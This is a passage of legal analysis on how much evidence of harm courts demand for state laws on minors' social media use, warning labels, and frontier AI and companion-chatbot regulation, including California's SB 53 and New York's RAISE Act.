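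The new judge, Eli Richardson, refused the injunction in June 2025. He reasoned that NetChoice's members would face enforcement only if Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti took one of them to court during the lawsuit. He also thought that the ordinary costs of complying with a law could not count as irreparable harm. Because he ruled on irreparable harm alone, he didn't consider whether the law was constitutional.

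In August 2026 the Sixth Circuit threw out his decision and told him to reconsider the request. The same three judges had heard the Ohio appeal on the same day in February, but this time Batchelder and Ritz were in the majority and Clay dissented.

Batchelder thought the threat of enforcement was real. Skrmetti had told the trial court that NetChoice's members were not complying and that he would not agree to delay enforcement. He promised ten days' notice before suing, but she thought this did little to reduce the threat, because a company that immediately agreed to comply could still owe penalties for past violations. The companies would have to spend money complying with a law that might be invalid or risk being sued. If they won later, they could not recover the money, since the state is generally immune from claims for damages. Nextdoor said the cost of identifying a new user would "dwarf"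 its average quarterly revenue per user.

Clay answered that companies could keep operating as usual until Skrmetti threatened one of them, and then ask for an injunction. He also noted that Nextdoor and Dreamwidth had stopped letting minors in Tennessee open accounts, which seemed to contradict their claims about cost. Blocking minors spares the two sites from building consent forms and parental tools, but they still have to pay for age checks, which Tennessee requires for every new user, including adults. Their decision is also evidence that the law was already keeping teenagers from speaking, even though Skrmetti had not enforced it.

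Skrmetti had claimed that "[m]ountains of research" supported him, while NetChoice had quoted the Surgeon General's advisory on correlation and called part of Kaliebe's declaration speculative. Batchelder described the dispute over the research in two paragraphs and left it to Richardson, along with the rest of the constitutional question. Her ruling did not block the law, which had by then been in effect for nearly twenty months.

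### Suing one site at a time

The Georgia decision lifted the injunction, but the panel held only that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win. Attorney General Chris Carr called the decision "a major win for Georgia families" (Manins, 2026, *Georgia can limit minors’ social media accounts, judges say*). The case now returns to Totenberg, and trial judges in Georgia, Florida and Alabama must follow the panel's reading of *Moody* in later facial challenges. The Supreme Court's order in the Mississippi case gives trial judges much less guidance because it contains no reasoning.

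Companies could respond with as-applied challenges. Ozerden granted as-applied relief to eight platforms before Mississippi had enforced the law against them. Totenberg thought such a claim was premature in Georgia because nobody had yet applied the law to a particular company, so there were no facts to judge. NetChoice could now try to supply those facts. In Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit suggested that if Richardson bases an injunction on costs, he consider limiting it to the members that claimed them, which would also require more evidence about individual companies.

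Dreamwidth would be a good company to start with. Georgia's lawyer described it as having about three employees and several hundred volunteers. Its co-owner told the Georgia court that its users include Russian and Chinese activists who rely on anonymity, and it doesn't sort posts with the kind of algorithm that worries legislators. A state would struggle to use studies of Instagram to justify age checks on Dreamwidth. But a win for Dreamwidth would leave the law in force for Instagram.

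Meta could sue on Instagram's behalf, but the case would then center on its own product. The state could demand Meta's internal research on teenagers, and a judge who applied strict scrutiny would have to decide what that research proved. Published studies would be less helpful because most measure time on social media in general. The two with the strongest causal evidence looked at adults using Facebook, another Meta product.

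## Can a state require warnings about a disputed harm?

A state can sometimes require warnings about a disputed harm, but the dispute makes this much harder. The Supreme Court lets states require businesses to disclose facts about what they sell, and judges review those requirements leniently as long as the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial." A judge may therefore have to decide whether scientists still disagree about a harm before choosing which legal test to apply. With a consent law or a time limit, the judge chooses the test first and looks at the evidence afterward, if at all.

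Vivek Murthy, then Surgeon General, made warnings a national issue in June 2024 when he called in the New York Times for a label on social media sites, like the one on cigarettes. The label would tell users that social media is associated with significant mental health harms for adolescents. Only Congress can order a Surgeon General's label, but states began to write their own. The idea gained support after courts blocked consent and age-check laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Move to Add Mental Health Warning Labels to Social Media* (2025).

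The comparison with tobacco helps the states less than it seems to. Congress required the first cigarette warning in 1965, a year after a Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The original label warned only that cigarettes "may be hazardous," which was weaker than the evidence supported. Murthy's advisory on social media reached no such conclusion about cause, so a label modeled on today's cigarette warnings would overstate the evidence.

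### The test for a required disclosure

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him partly because he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. The Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because it informs customers, so a business has little ground to object when it must give them one more fact.

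Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a disclosure that is reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome. It doesn't have to show that a milder measure would fail. But this standard applies only to commercial speech, and the required message must be factual and uncontroversial. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit defined an uncontroversial statement as one whose truth is "not subject to good-faith scientific or evidentiary dispute" and which isn't an integral part of a live political or moral debate.

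If the speech is commercial but the message is disputed, courts apply a form of intermediate scrutiny, and the state must show that the warning directly advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary. If the speech isn't commercial, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, because requiring a company to deliver a message dictates the content of its speech.

The wording of a warning helps determine whether it is in dispute. Berkeley, California, made phone shops tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The Ninth Circuit upheld the notice in 2019, although nobody had proved the radiation dangerous, because the statement about the guidelines was true. Texas, by contrast, wanted pornography sites to warn that their material is proven to harm brain development. The Fifth Circuit refused to apply *Zauderer*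 in its 2024 decision because people disputed the warnings widely and in good faith. (The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in the same case concerned only the age checks.)

### What Colorado asked platforms to tell minors

Colorado's Healthier Social Media Use by Youth Act of 2024 covered platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), each platform had to give users under 18 information to help them understand how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. The information had to be supported by peer-reviewed articles or by a resource bank created by the act.

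Colorado's act let a company design its own notice, guided by standards that the state had not yet published, or show a pop-up to users who had said they were under 18. The pop-up had to appear once they had spent an hour on the site in a day, or if they were on it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and then return at least every 30 minutes. Violations could cost up to $20,000 for each user affected. Senator Judy Amabile, one of the act's sponsors, called it "so benign," according to CPR News' *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025).

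NetChoice sued in August 2025. In *The Attorney General's Opposition to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Colorado relied on the Surgeon General's advisory and on two findings that legislators had written into the act. One was the advisory's "double the risk" figure. The other came from a review of 42 studies, which found a consistent relationship between excessive use and both poor sleep and depression. The state's lawyers claimed only that this research suggested "a connection," which is accurate. They cited the Berkeley case to argue that a warning doesn't require certainty, and Murthy's newspaper article as evidence that notices were likely to work.

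### A ruling that avoided the science

Judge William Martínez blocked the requirement on November 6, 2025, eight weeks before it was due to take effect. He held that the notices probably weren't commercial speech, so *Zauderer* didn't apply whether or not the research was settled. He quoted the definitions of "factual" and "uncontroversial" but didn't decide whether the notices met them.

In his view, a notice about social media and minors' health does much more than propose a sale. It is not an advertisement, it concerns social media in general rather than a particular product, and companies have no financial reason to publish it. But the same is true of the warning on a pack of cigarettes, which concerns smoking rather than one brand, and which tobacco companies have no financial reason to print. The Colorado Attorney General's *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2026) objected that on this reasoning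 no product warning would count as commercial speech. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible."

Martínez's better argument was that a feed differs from a cigarette. Relying on *Moody*, he compared a curated feed to a newspaper's editorial page. NetChoice later likened the notices to government warnings before movies or on book jackets, according to MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026). Colorado replied that a state could surely require a warning on a newspaper printed on paper that catches fire in the sun. It probably could, but the fire has nothing to do with reading the newspaper. A feed can harm a teenager only if the teenager looks at it, so a closer comparison would be a notice on a novel warning that people who read late at night lose sleep.

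The strength of the newspaper comparison depends on the feed, because *Moody* left open whether feeds driven only by users' behavior are expressive. The Colorado Attorney General pointed out that in August 2026 the federal trial court in San Jose, in a case brought by Meta, held that personalized feeds based on algorithms' "number-crunching capabilities" are not expressive.

Martínez applied strict scrutiny and accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people about the risks of excessive use. He thought the state could inform them itself, as it was already doing with its resource bank, or give companies incentives to do so voluntarily. Colorado's lawyers answered that a class at school would not work as well as a notice on the screen. That is plausible, since a teenager scrolling at 1 a.m. is unlikely to consult a state website, but the lawyers had offered no evidence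 for it. Martínez also doubted that a small gain in effectiveness would be enough. The lawyers' claim is easy to test, unlike the effect of years of social media use, because researchers could assign some teenagers to see the pop-ups and others to get the same information at school.

Martínez also wrote that every notice would have to convey Colorado's belief that excessive use may be risky, but the act didn't state that requirement. Its resource bank included research on how online spaces help gay and transgender teenagers, and a company might have tried to comply by citing that research.

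### The appeal Colorado dropped

Colorado appealed in December 2025. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting the state. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, and other opponents argued that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial," according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026).

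The state's main answer was that if the research is equivocal, companies can say so in their notices. Its lawyers also gave an example of a notice for YouTube: "Time for a break? Research shows that sleep can improve mental and physical health."

Nobody could reasonably dispute the example sentence, but it avoids the scientific controversy by not mentioning social media at all. It probably wouldn't help a 14-year-old understand "the impact of social media on the developing brain," as the act required. The example was more useful on the question of burden. YouTube already turns on bedtime reminders by default for users it knows are under 18, and Meta tells teenagers to leave its apps after 60 minutes a day. Companies that send such notices voluntarily can't easily claim that a similar one would drown out their own speech.

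Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, before the Tenth Circuit ruled, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the state. The preliminary injunction therefore stands, and no appeals court has reviewed Martínez's view that the notices aren't commercial speech.

### Minnesota, New York and California

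Minnesota's law, which Governor Tim Walz signed in June 2025, leaves companies much less choice. Every user, including adults, must see a label at each visit and acknowledge it. The label must warn of "potential negative mental health impacts". According to SAVE (2026), a suicide prevention group that campaigned for the law, the label must also direct people to resources such as the 988 crisis line.

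NetChoice sued on April 29, 2026. In its complaint, NetChoice (2026) described a four-page list of approved warnings and objected to a ban on adding "extraneous information" that makes the label less prominent. The Ninth Circuit had upheld Berkeley's phone notice partly because shops could add their own comments to it. Companies could still reply elsewhere on their sites, but a user who has clicked past Minnesota's label may never see the reply.

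By June the state had issued two very different sets of warnings, as NetChoice (2026) pointed out in an amended complaint. Officials may have been unsure what the evidence supports, or they may have been correcting the text to match it. NetChoice also argued that the harm is the subject of "intense scholarly and social debate," according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026). Minnesota defends the label as commercial speech that gives residents accurate information about their health.

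Minnesota's law was due to take effect on July 1, but it was on hold that day because of the lawsuit (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*). The state has asked Judge Nancy Brasel to dismiss the case, which NetChoice opposes. If she finds the label is commercial speech, she can compare the state's exact words with the research. Martínez could not make that comparison in Colorado because the companies had not yet written any text.

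New York's warnings concern addictive features, according to *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* (Mion, 2026). That focus could help the state if the warnings describe what the features do and make no claim about depression. But NetChoice objects that users will also have to view warnings about mental health. Its November 2026 complaint relies on the Colorado injunction, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*, although one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another. The New York law had not yet taken effect when NetChoice sued.

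NetChoice has also sued over California's warning labels. In 2025 the state's legislators were considering one warning when a user first opens a site and another after three hours of use, according to The New York Sun's *‘Big Tech’ Sues To Stop Colorado Law*.

### Two sample warnings

Suppose a state is choosing between two labels:

- "Social media causes depression in teenagers."
- "Teenagers who use social media more tend to report slightly more symptoms of depression. Researchers disagree about whether social media is the cause."

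The causal label would probably fail the *Zauderer* test, because Haidt would defend it and Odgers would reject it. A court that considered the label commercial speech would then apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state would have to justify making companies take one side of the dispute.

Almost any researcher in the dispute could accept the label about an association. Ferguson might object that the association is too small to mention, though the word "slightly" partly addresses that. The larger problem is that readers tend to infer a cause when they read about a link, especially in a warning box. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit considered California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, which an agency of the World Health Organization had classified as a probable carcinogen. The state offered a version that included the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's disagreement. The court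 still rejected it, partly because the warning as a whole implied the disputed claim that glyphosate was unsafe.

Because of that decision, a label's placement matters as well as its wording. The accurate text is more likely to be upheld in an occasional notice like Colorado's than in a box that every Minnesotan must click past at each visit. Under Martínez's reasoning, however, the text would fail in either place even though it is accurate. He would apply strict scrutiny because the notice isn't commercial, and would probably tell the state to publish those two sentences itself.

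Many legislators prefer a compromise, such as a label stating that social media "can" harm mental health. The label is true for the imaginary group of 1,000 students, because social media badly hurts 85 of them. But a student can't learn from the label how likely she is to be one of the 85, and she may conclude that she probably is.

### Could companies keep a dispute alive?

If any scientific dispute can defeat a warning requirement, companies have a reason to prolong the dispute. Tobacco companies did this for decades by paying for research and publicity that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The Fifth Circuit's definition offers some protection against this tactic because only a good-faith dispute counts. A company's dislike of a warning isn't enough to defeat it either. When the same court upheld graphic cigarette warnings in 2024, it observed that if dislike were enough, "the government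 could never compel any disclosure."

The dispute over social media currently looks genuine, since Murthy's office and the National Academies committee both found weaknesses in the evidence independently of NetChoice. But companies can prolong even a genuine dispute by withholding data. The good-faith requirement doesn't prevent this, because the researchers who remain uncertain are acting in good faith.

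The companies' objection also has merit. If a state could require a warning on any expressive product based on a correlation, a legislature that disliked the press could survey heavy news readers, find that they are more anxious than other people, and require newspapers to print the result on the front page. Newspapers would have good reason to object even if the survey were sound, and the principle that protects them can't depend on whether a judge thinks Instagram is worse for people than the news.

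A label that describes an association makes it harder for companies to block a warning by prolonging the scientific dispute, because the label already conveys the uncertainty. The objection about newspapers remains, since it would apply to a true statement too. A state could avoid relying on the research by requiring a site to show a teenager how long she has used it that day. That number wouldn't be in scientific dispute, but she would still have to decide whether three hours is too much.

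## What do these cases imply for AI safety laws?

No court has yet decided how much evidence of harm a state needs before it may regulate the most capable AI systems. The social media cases are a good guide to laws about chatbots and minors, where the harms and legal arguments are much the same. They are a poorer guide to laws about catastrophic risk, most of which require companies to publish plans and report accidents without restricting public access to the product. A November 2026 ruling on climate disclosures is probably more useful for those laws than any case NetChoice has brought.

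### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety plan that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, uses outside testers, and protects unreleased models from theft.

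California's legislators defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

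SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law doesn't forbid the release of any model, and each company sets its own risk thresholds.

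New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had signed an earlier version in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) concludes that the final act closely tracks California's law. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. New York's act also lets the state's Department of Financial Services write and enforce rules. The bill that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, went much further and would have barred a large developer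 from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm."

Illinois has also enacted a frontier law built on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A different California law, SB 243 of 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. An operator must have a procedure to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. The operator must also disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors." Anyone injured by a violation can sue. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed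 further legislation requiring AI companies to adopt guardrails against teen suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

### The first challenges

The most important pending case challenges California's AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, discriminates by viewpoint, destroys the value of trade secrets and is too vague. The trial court applied intermediate scrutiny and refused a preliminary injunction, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit took up the company's appeal on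 November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision ten days later.

The two sides mainly disagree about which legal test applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" that helps customers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, made the same argument in a brief (LASST, 2026) and wants the lenient standard that *Zauderer* allows for factual disclosures. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, also asked for relaxed review, although free-speech groups have often opposed the social media laws.

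A broad ruling for xAI could undo SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, as some fear, according to Transformer, but it wouldn't necessarily undo them all. The court could also rule for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness, which would threaten other laws much less. SB 53 has a provision that lets companies redact sensitive details. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, considers such provisions a "safety valve" against trade-secret claims. A Ninth Circuit ruling also wouldn't bind courts in New York or Illinois. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the LASST brief, said xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low."

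xAI's other First Amendment suit resembles the cases in which courts ruled without weighing harm. Minnesota banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from clothed ones, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed, and did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. NetChoice waited a year to sue Georgia and still won its first injunction, so companies can't count on judges treating delay alike.

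Other attacks on AI laws have little to do with evidence of harm. The U.S. Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, objecting that the law exempts AI systems used to increase diversity, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. President Trump had ordered the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Colorado agreed not to enforce its law against xAI until the court rules on an injunction, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported. A state with excellent evidence of harm could still lose such a case, because the federal government's complaint is about discrimination.

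### The climate ruling

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California laws that require large companies to report on climate change. It is the appellate decision that comes closest to addressing what a state may make a company publish about danger, though it did not involve an AI company.

The Ninth Circuit let California enforce the part of SB 253 that requires companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court considered these figures factual, compared them to "product warnings in capital markets," and applied intermediate scrutiny, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). California also had evidence that mandatory reporting works, from studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8%. But the court applied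 strict scrutiny to the requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions, which it thought too remote from a company's own business, and held that this requirement probably fails that test.

The other law, which requires companies to report the financial risks that climate change poses to them, probably fails too. The court objected that companies would have to predict things like future legislation and damage to their reputations, and make value judgments on a politically contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The decision is preliminary, one judge partly dissented, and the full court or the Supreme Court could still review it.

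SB 53 covers both facts and predictions. A model's release date, the languages it supports, and test results such as "the model broke into the test network in six of ten attempts" are facts about the company's own product. But "we judge the risk of a catastrophe to be low" is a prediction about an uncertain future. If the company fears that a customer will misuse the model, the statement is also a prediction about other people's conduct, which was the problem with the reports on suppliers and customers.

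California has some good replies. SB 53 requires a company to describe its own methods in its own words, and a company that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely may say so and explain why. The major developers published safety plans voluntarily before the law required them, so they can't easily claim that the requirement forces them to express an opinion they don't hold. California can also answer the usual suggestion that a state should encourage voluntary disclosure instead of requiring it. Its Legislature recorded that the voluntary reports were not all "consistent and sufficient," which is at least a reason to think encouragement is not enough.

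California would have a harder time proving that the safety plans SB 53 requires help. In the climate case, the court credited studies of what happened after emissions reporting became mandatory. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and catastrophes are so rare that years without one would be almost no evidence that the plans had prevented any. California would do better to claim an interest in informing the public and the government, because a plan serves that interest as soon as it is published. The state would still need evidence to support that interest. The climate court rejected California's stated interest in preventing misleading claims by companies because the state had not shown that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled anyone.

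The court also suggested that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly, without making companies speak. Applied to AI, that reasoning favors requiring a company to secure its models over requiring it to explain publicly how it secures them. Disclosure rules can be more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges, even though most legislators consider them the milder option.

### Familiar problems with the evidence

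Like the states that cite the Surgeon General, California relied on an official report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor had commissioned. Its legislators also cited testimony from their own hearings. This record is stronger than Utah's, because Utah did not show Judge Shelby that its legislature had considered any research. But California's legislators concluded only that AI advances "could pose potential catastrophic risk," which is hedged twice. A judge who read that finding as strictly as Shelby read the advisory would conclude that the state had identified a possibility, and *Brown* requires an "actual problem."

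AI companies also hold much of the best evidence, as social media companies do. Outsiders mostly know what a developer chooses to publish, while the developer also knows how its unreleased models behave. In its brief on the training-data law, the Knight First Amendment Institute described "information monopolies" that transparency laws can disrupt.

If a state must prove a danger before it may require disclosure, it needs the information that the disclosure would supply. The social media laws mostly avoided this problem. Judge Batchelder treated the companies' control of data as a reason to discount NetChoice's complaint about correlation. Her point suits a disclosure law better than Ohio's consent rule, because published test results would give researchers data and a parent's signature would not. A judge could sensibly ask for less proof of harm when the law's purpose is to find out whether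 there is harm. But a state could use the same argument to demand any information from anyone, so the judge would still need some reason to suspect harm in the area the state wants to investigate.

SB 53's ban on false statements could bring the scientific dispute into court even if nobody challenges the law. Suppose a developer's chief executive announces that its newest model "poses no catastrophic risk," and California's attorney general sues. The state would have to show that the statement was false or misleading, and the company would call experts who agree with the statement. SB 53 protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so the company should win if serious experts are divided. The state could win much more easily against a company that hid its own test results than against one that was merely optimistic.

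### A forecast, or a test result?

The evidence that frontier models could cause the kind of catastrophe SB 53 describes consists of forecasts, reasoning about how a disaster might happen, and tests of what models can do. Researchers can count depressed teenagers, even though they disagree about the cause of the depression, but they cannot count such catastrophes and compare years with and without frontier models.

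Two lines of Supreme Court reasoning differ on how much evidence an AI safety law would need. Under the sliding scale from *Shrink Missouri*, a novel or implausible harm needs more evidence, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control and kills 50 people would be a very novel harm. But the Court has also accepted common sense where a question can't be studied, as it did with public confidence in judges in *Williams-Yulee*. That argument was weak in Ohio's case but is stronger for a catastrophe that nobody can ethically or practically produce in an experiment.

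As with the imagined curfew, much depends on how the state words the harm. Criminals have broken into computers for decades, and it is easy to believe that a machine that is good at hacking will help them. California's definition includes both this familiar danger and loss of control, which is much harder to support from experience. A legislature that fears a court challenge might give each danger its own findings and evidence, so that doubts about loss of control don't weaken the case for addressing the others.

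Test results can change where a harm falls on the scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models can break into simulated company networks. It could report, for example, that a new model broke into a well-secured simulated network in every attempt without human help, but with its safeguards turned off and nobody defending the network.

That result would be much better evidence for a judge than a survey in which experts put the chance of an AI disaster at anything from 1% to 40%. The method is open to inspection, another laboratory can repeat the test, and a lawyer can cross-examine whoever ran it. It also avoids the main weakness of the social media studies, which is uncertainty about whether social media use causes poor mental health or results from it. When a model breaks into a network in a controlled test, the direction of causation is clear.

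The result would still not prove that a catastrophe is likely. Before such a model could cause a billion dollars of damage, somebody would have to obtain it, get past its safeguards or steal a copy without them, attack an important network, and defeat the people defending it. A legislature has to predict each of those steps, which *Turner* probably allows because each is a reasonable inference from the test and from ordinary experience of crime. But a company would argue, relying on the usual reading of *Brown*, that a capability is not yet an "actual problem."

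How much such a test helps also depends on the law it supports. A result obtained with the safeguards off would be direct evidence for a rule about protecting models from theft, since a thief may be able to remove the safeguards. It would be weaker evidence for a ban on selling access to a model whose safeguards are on. To support that ban, a state would want tests in which skilled people tried to defeat the safeguards and often succeeded.

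### A short list of companies

NetChoice lost in Georgia because it had not even listed which of its own members the law covered. A challenger to SB 53 could do that easily, because few companies have both trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in a year. The challenger could describe each of them in a few pages. Similarly, New York replaced a test based on computing power with one based on revenue, and Morrison Foerster expects this to narrow the group with the heaviest duties (*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

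So states that regulate frontier AI are less likely to win because a challenge is incomplete, as Georgia did. A challenger would still have some work to do under *Moody*, because SB 53 imposes many separate duties, and a confidential report to an emergency office raises different questions from a plan on a public website. But a developer could also sue on its own behalf and explain how each duty affects it. It would be asserting its own rights, so the dispute over who may assert teenagers' rights would mostly not arise.

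A law that covers only a few developers also carries a legal risk for the state. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink partly because only a handful of newspapers had to pay it, and singling out a few publishers gives a government a way to punish them. California's defense is that it chose the developers by computing power and revenue, which have nothing to do with their opinions.

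The revenue threshold is also open to the objection that Judge Brooks made in Arkansas, where the law exempted smaller companies however harmful their content. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and a challenger would surely quote that. California has a better explanation than Arkansas gave for exempting Snapchat. Its legislators placed the danger in the future and wanted to spare small companies in the meantime, and smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents.

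### Two imaginary laws before the Ohio judges

Suppose Ohio passes two AI laws. One copies California's requirement that developers publish and follow a safety plan. The other bans releasing any model that, with its safeguards off, breaks into a standard simulated company network in more than half its attempts. Legislators held hearings, received a report from a panel of academics, and obtained a test result like the imagined one from the UK institute. Developers sue, and the case reaches Judges Clay, Batchelder and Ritz, who reason as they did about parental consent.

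Clay would probably apply strict scrutiny to the safety plan requirement, since Ohio would be telling companies what subject to write about, but he would still uphold it. He would ask whether the link between capable AI and serious cyberattacks is "neither novel nor implausible," and the tests would easily convince him that it is. If the developers filed no evidence of their own, he might count their silence against them, as he did with NetChoice. He called parental consent a "marginal burden," and publishing a plan that a company already has is a lighter one.

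The release ban would be harder for him to uphold. He could call it a rule about a model's "objective effects" rather than about ideas. But a willing parent could satisfy Ohio's consent law in minutes, while a developer couldn't lift this ban by signing anything. He would have to explain why Ohio couldn't let the company release the model with its safeguards on, or only to vetted security firms. In the social media case, he assumed without evidence that parents' involvement would reduce the harm. If he similarly assumed that safeguards would fail, he could uphold the ban too.

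Ritz would accept that the danger is real and ask whether each law addresses it. He objected that Ohio's consent law did nothing for a girl whose father approved her account. The safety plan has a similar gap, because a company can publish a careless plan, follow it, and still release a dangerous model. Ritz may find the plan too weak if Ohio claims that it prevents catastrophes. He would have much less reason to strike it down if Ohio claims only that the public should know what the company does, because the plan fits that purpose and takes nothing away from anyone.

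He would probably reject the ban as too broad. It would stop a hospital from using a model to summarize records and a novelist from using it as an editor, because the model might break into networks if someone removed its safeguards. He thought Ohio could have outlawed the contract terms it disliked, and he would likely think it could require strong safeguards and punish hackers. Ohio could improve its chances by testing the model as the public would receive it. The ban would be much easier to defend if the model still broke into networks with its safeguards on, though the novelist would still lose access to it.

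Batchelder would first want to know everything the laws cover. For the ban, that means chatbots on a website, access sold to businesses, and model files that anyone may download. Courts could treat these differently. Her court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model file has a weaker claim to that protection because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody reads. A chatbot's replies look much more like speech. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, a Florida trial judge declined to hold that a chatbot's words are speech.

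In the social media case, Batchelder ruled for Ohio because NetChoice had not supplied that account. Five or six AI developers could supply it, and she would then have to answer the question she left open, whether significant but uncertain evidence can justify a restriction on speech. Her answer would decide the case, since Clay would likely uphold the ban and Ritz would likely reject it. Her opinion on parental consent shows sympathy for a state facing companies that hold the data, but it contains no rule that would predict her vote.

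### Why the comparison may mislead

A defender of AI laws could object that the social media cases are the wrong comparison. NetChoice wins because consent rules and time limits keep people from lawful speech, and judges demand evidence to justify that restriction. Governments have long made manufacturers test aircraft, report side effects of drugs and keep dangerous materials locked up, without having to satisfy *Brown*. If a duty to secure a model or report an accident doesn't restrict speech, the state needs only a rational reason for it, even if scientists disagree about the harm. California kept its rules on personalized feeds without proving any harm, because NetChoice hadn't shown that they restricted speech.

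The second part of the objection is that the Supreme Court has accepted predictions about security threats that it would not have accepted about video games. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it let Congress forbid Americans to give even peaceful legal training to terrorist groups, and wrote that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle." In January 2025 it upheld the federal law that required TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or have it shut out of the American market, relying on a prediction of what China might do with Americans' data. A court that sees an AI cyberattack as a security threat may therefore not consider the cases on social media and teenagers' mental health at all.

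Much of this argument is right. It is most convincing for accident reports, confidential summaries to the state, protection against theft and protection for whistleblowers, where the social media cases are probably of little relevance. It is weaker for published opinions about risk, as the climate ruling shows, and for a ban on releasing a system whose main product is text. The security cases also involved Congress and the president, who are responsible for foreign affairs, so a judge might give Ohio's forecast about Chinese hackers less weight than the State Department's.

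The objection mostly fails for companion chatbots. California's break reminder is a milder version of Colorado's pop-up, which Judge Martínez blocked. The statement that chatbots are not suitable "for some minors" is true, but it helps any one child as little as a label stating that social media "can" do harm. Rules against replies that encourage suicide plainly regulate content, but they would still be easier to defend than a parental consent law because they address only the dangerous replies. Researchers have also had far less time to study chatbots than social media, so a state that blames chatbots for a general decline in teenagers' mental health would have even less evidence than Utah did.

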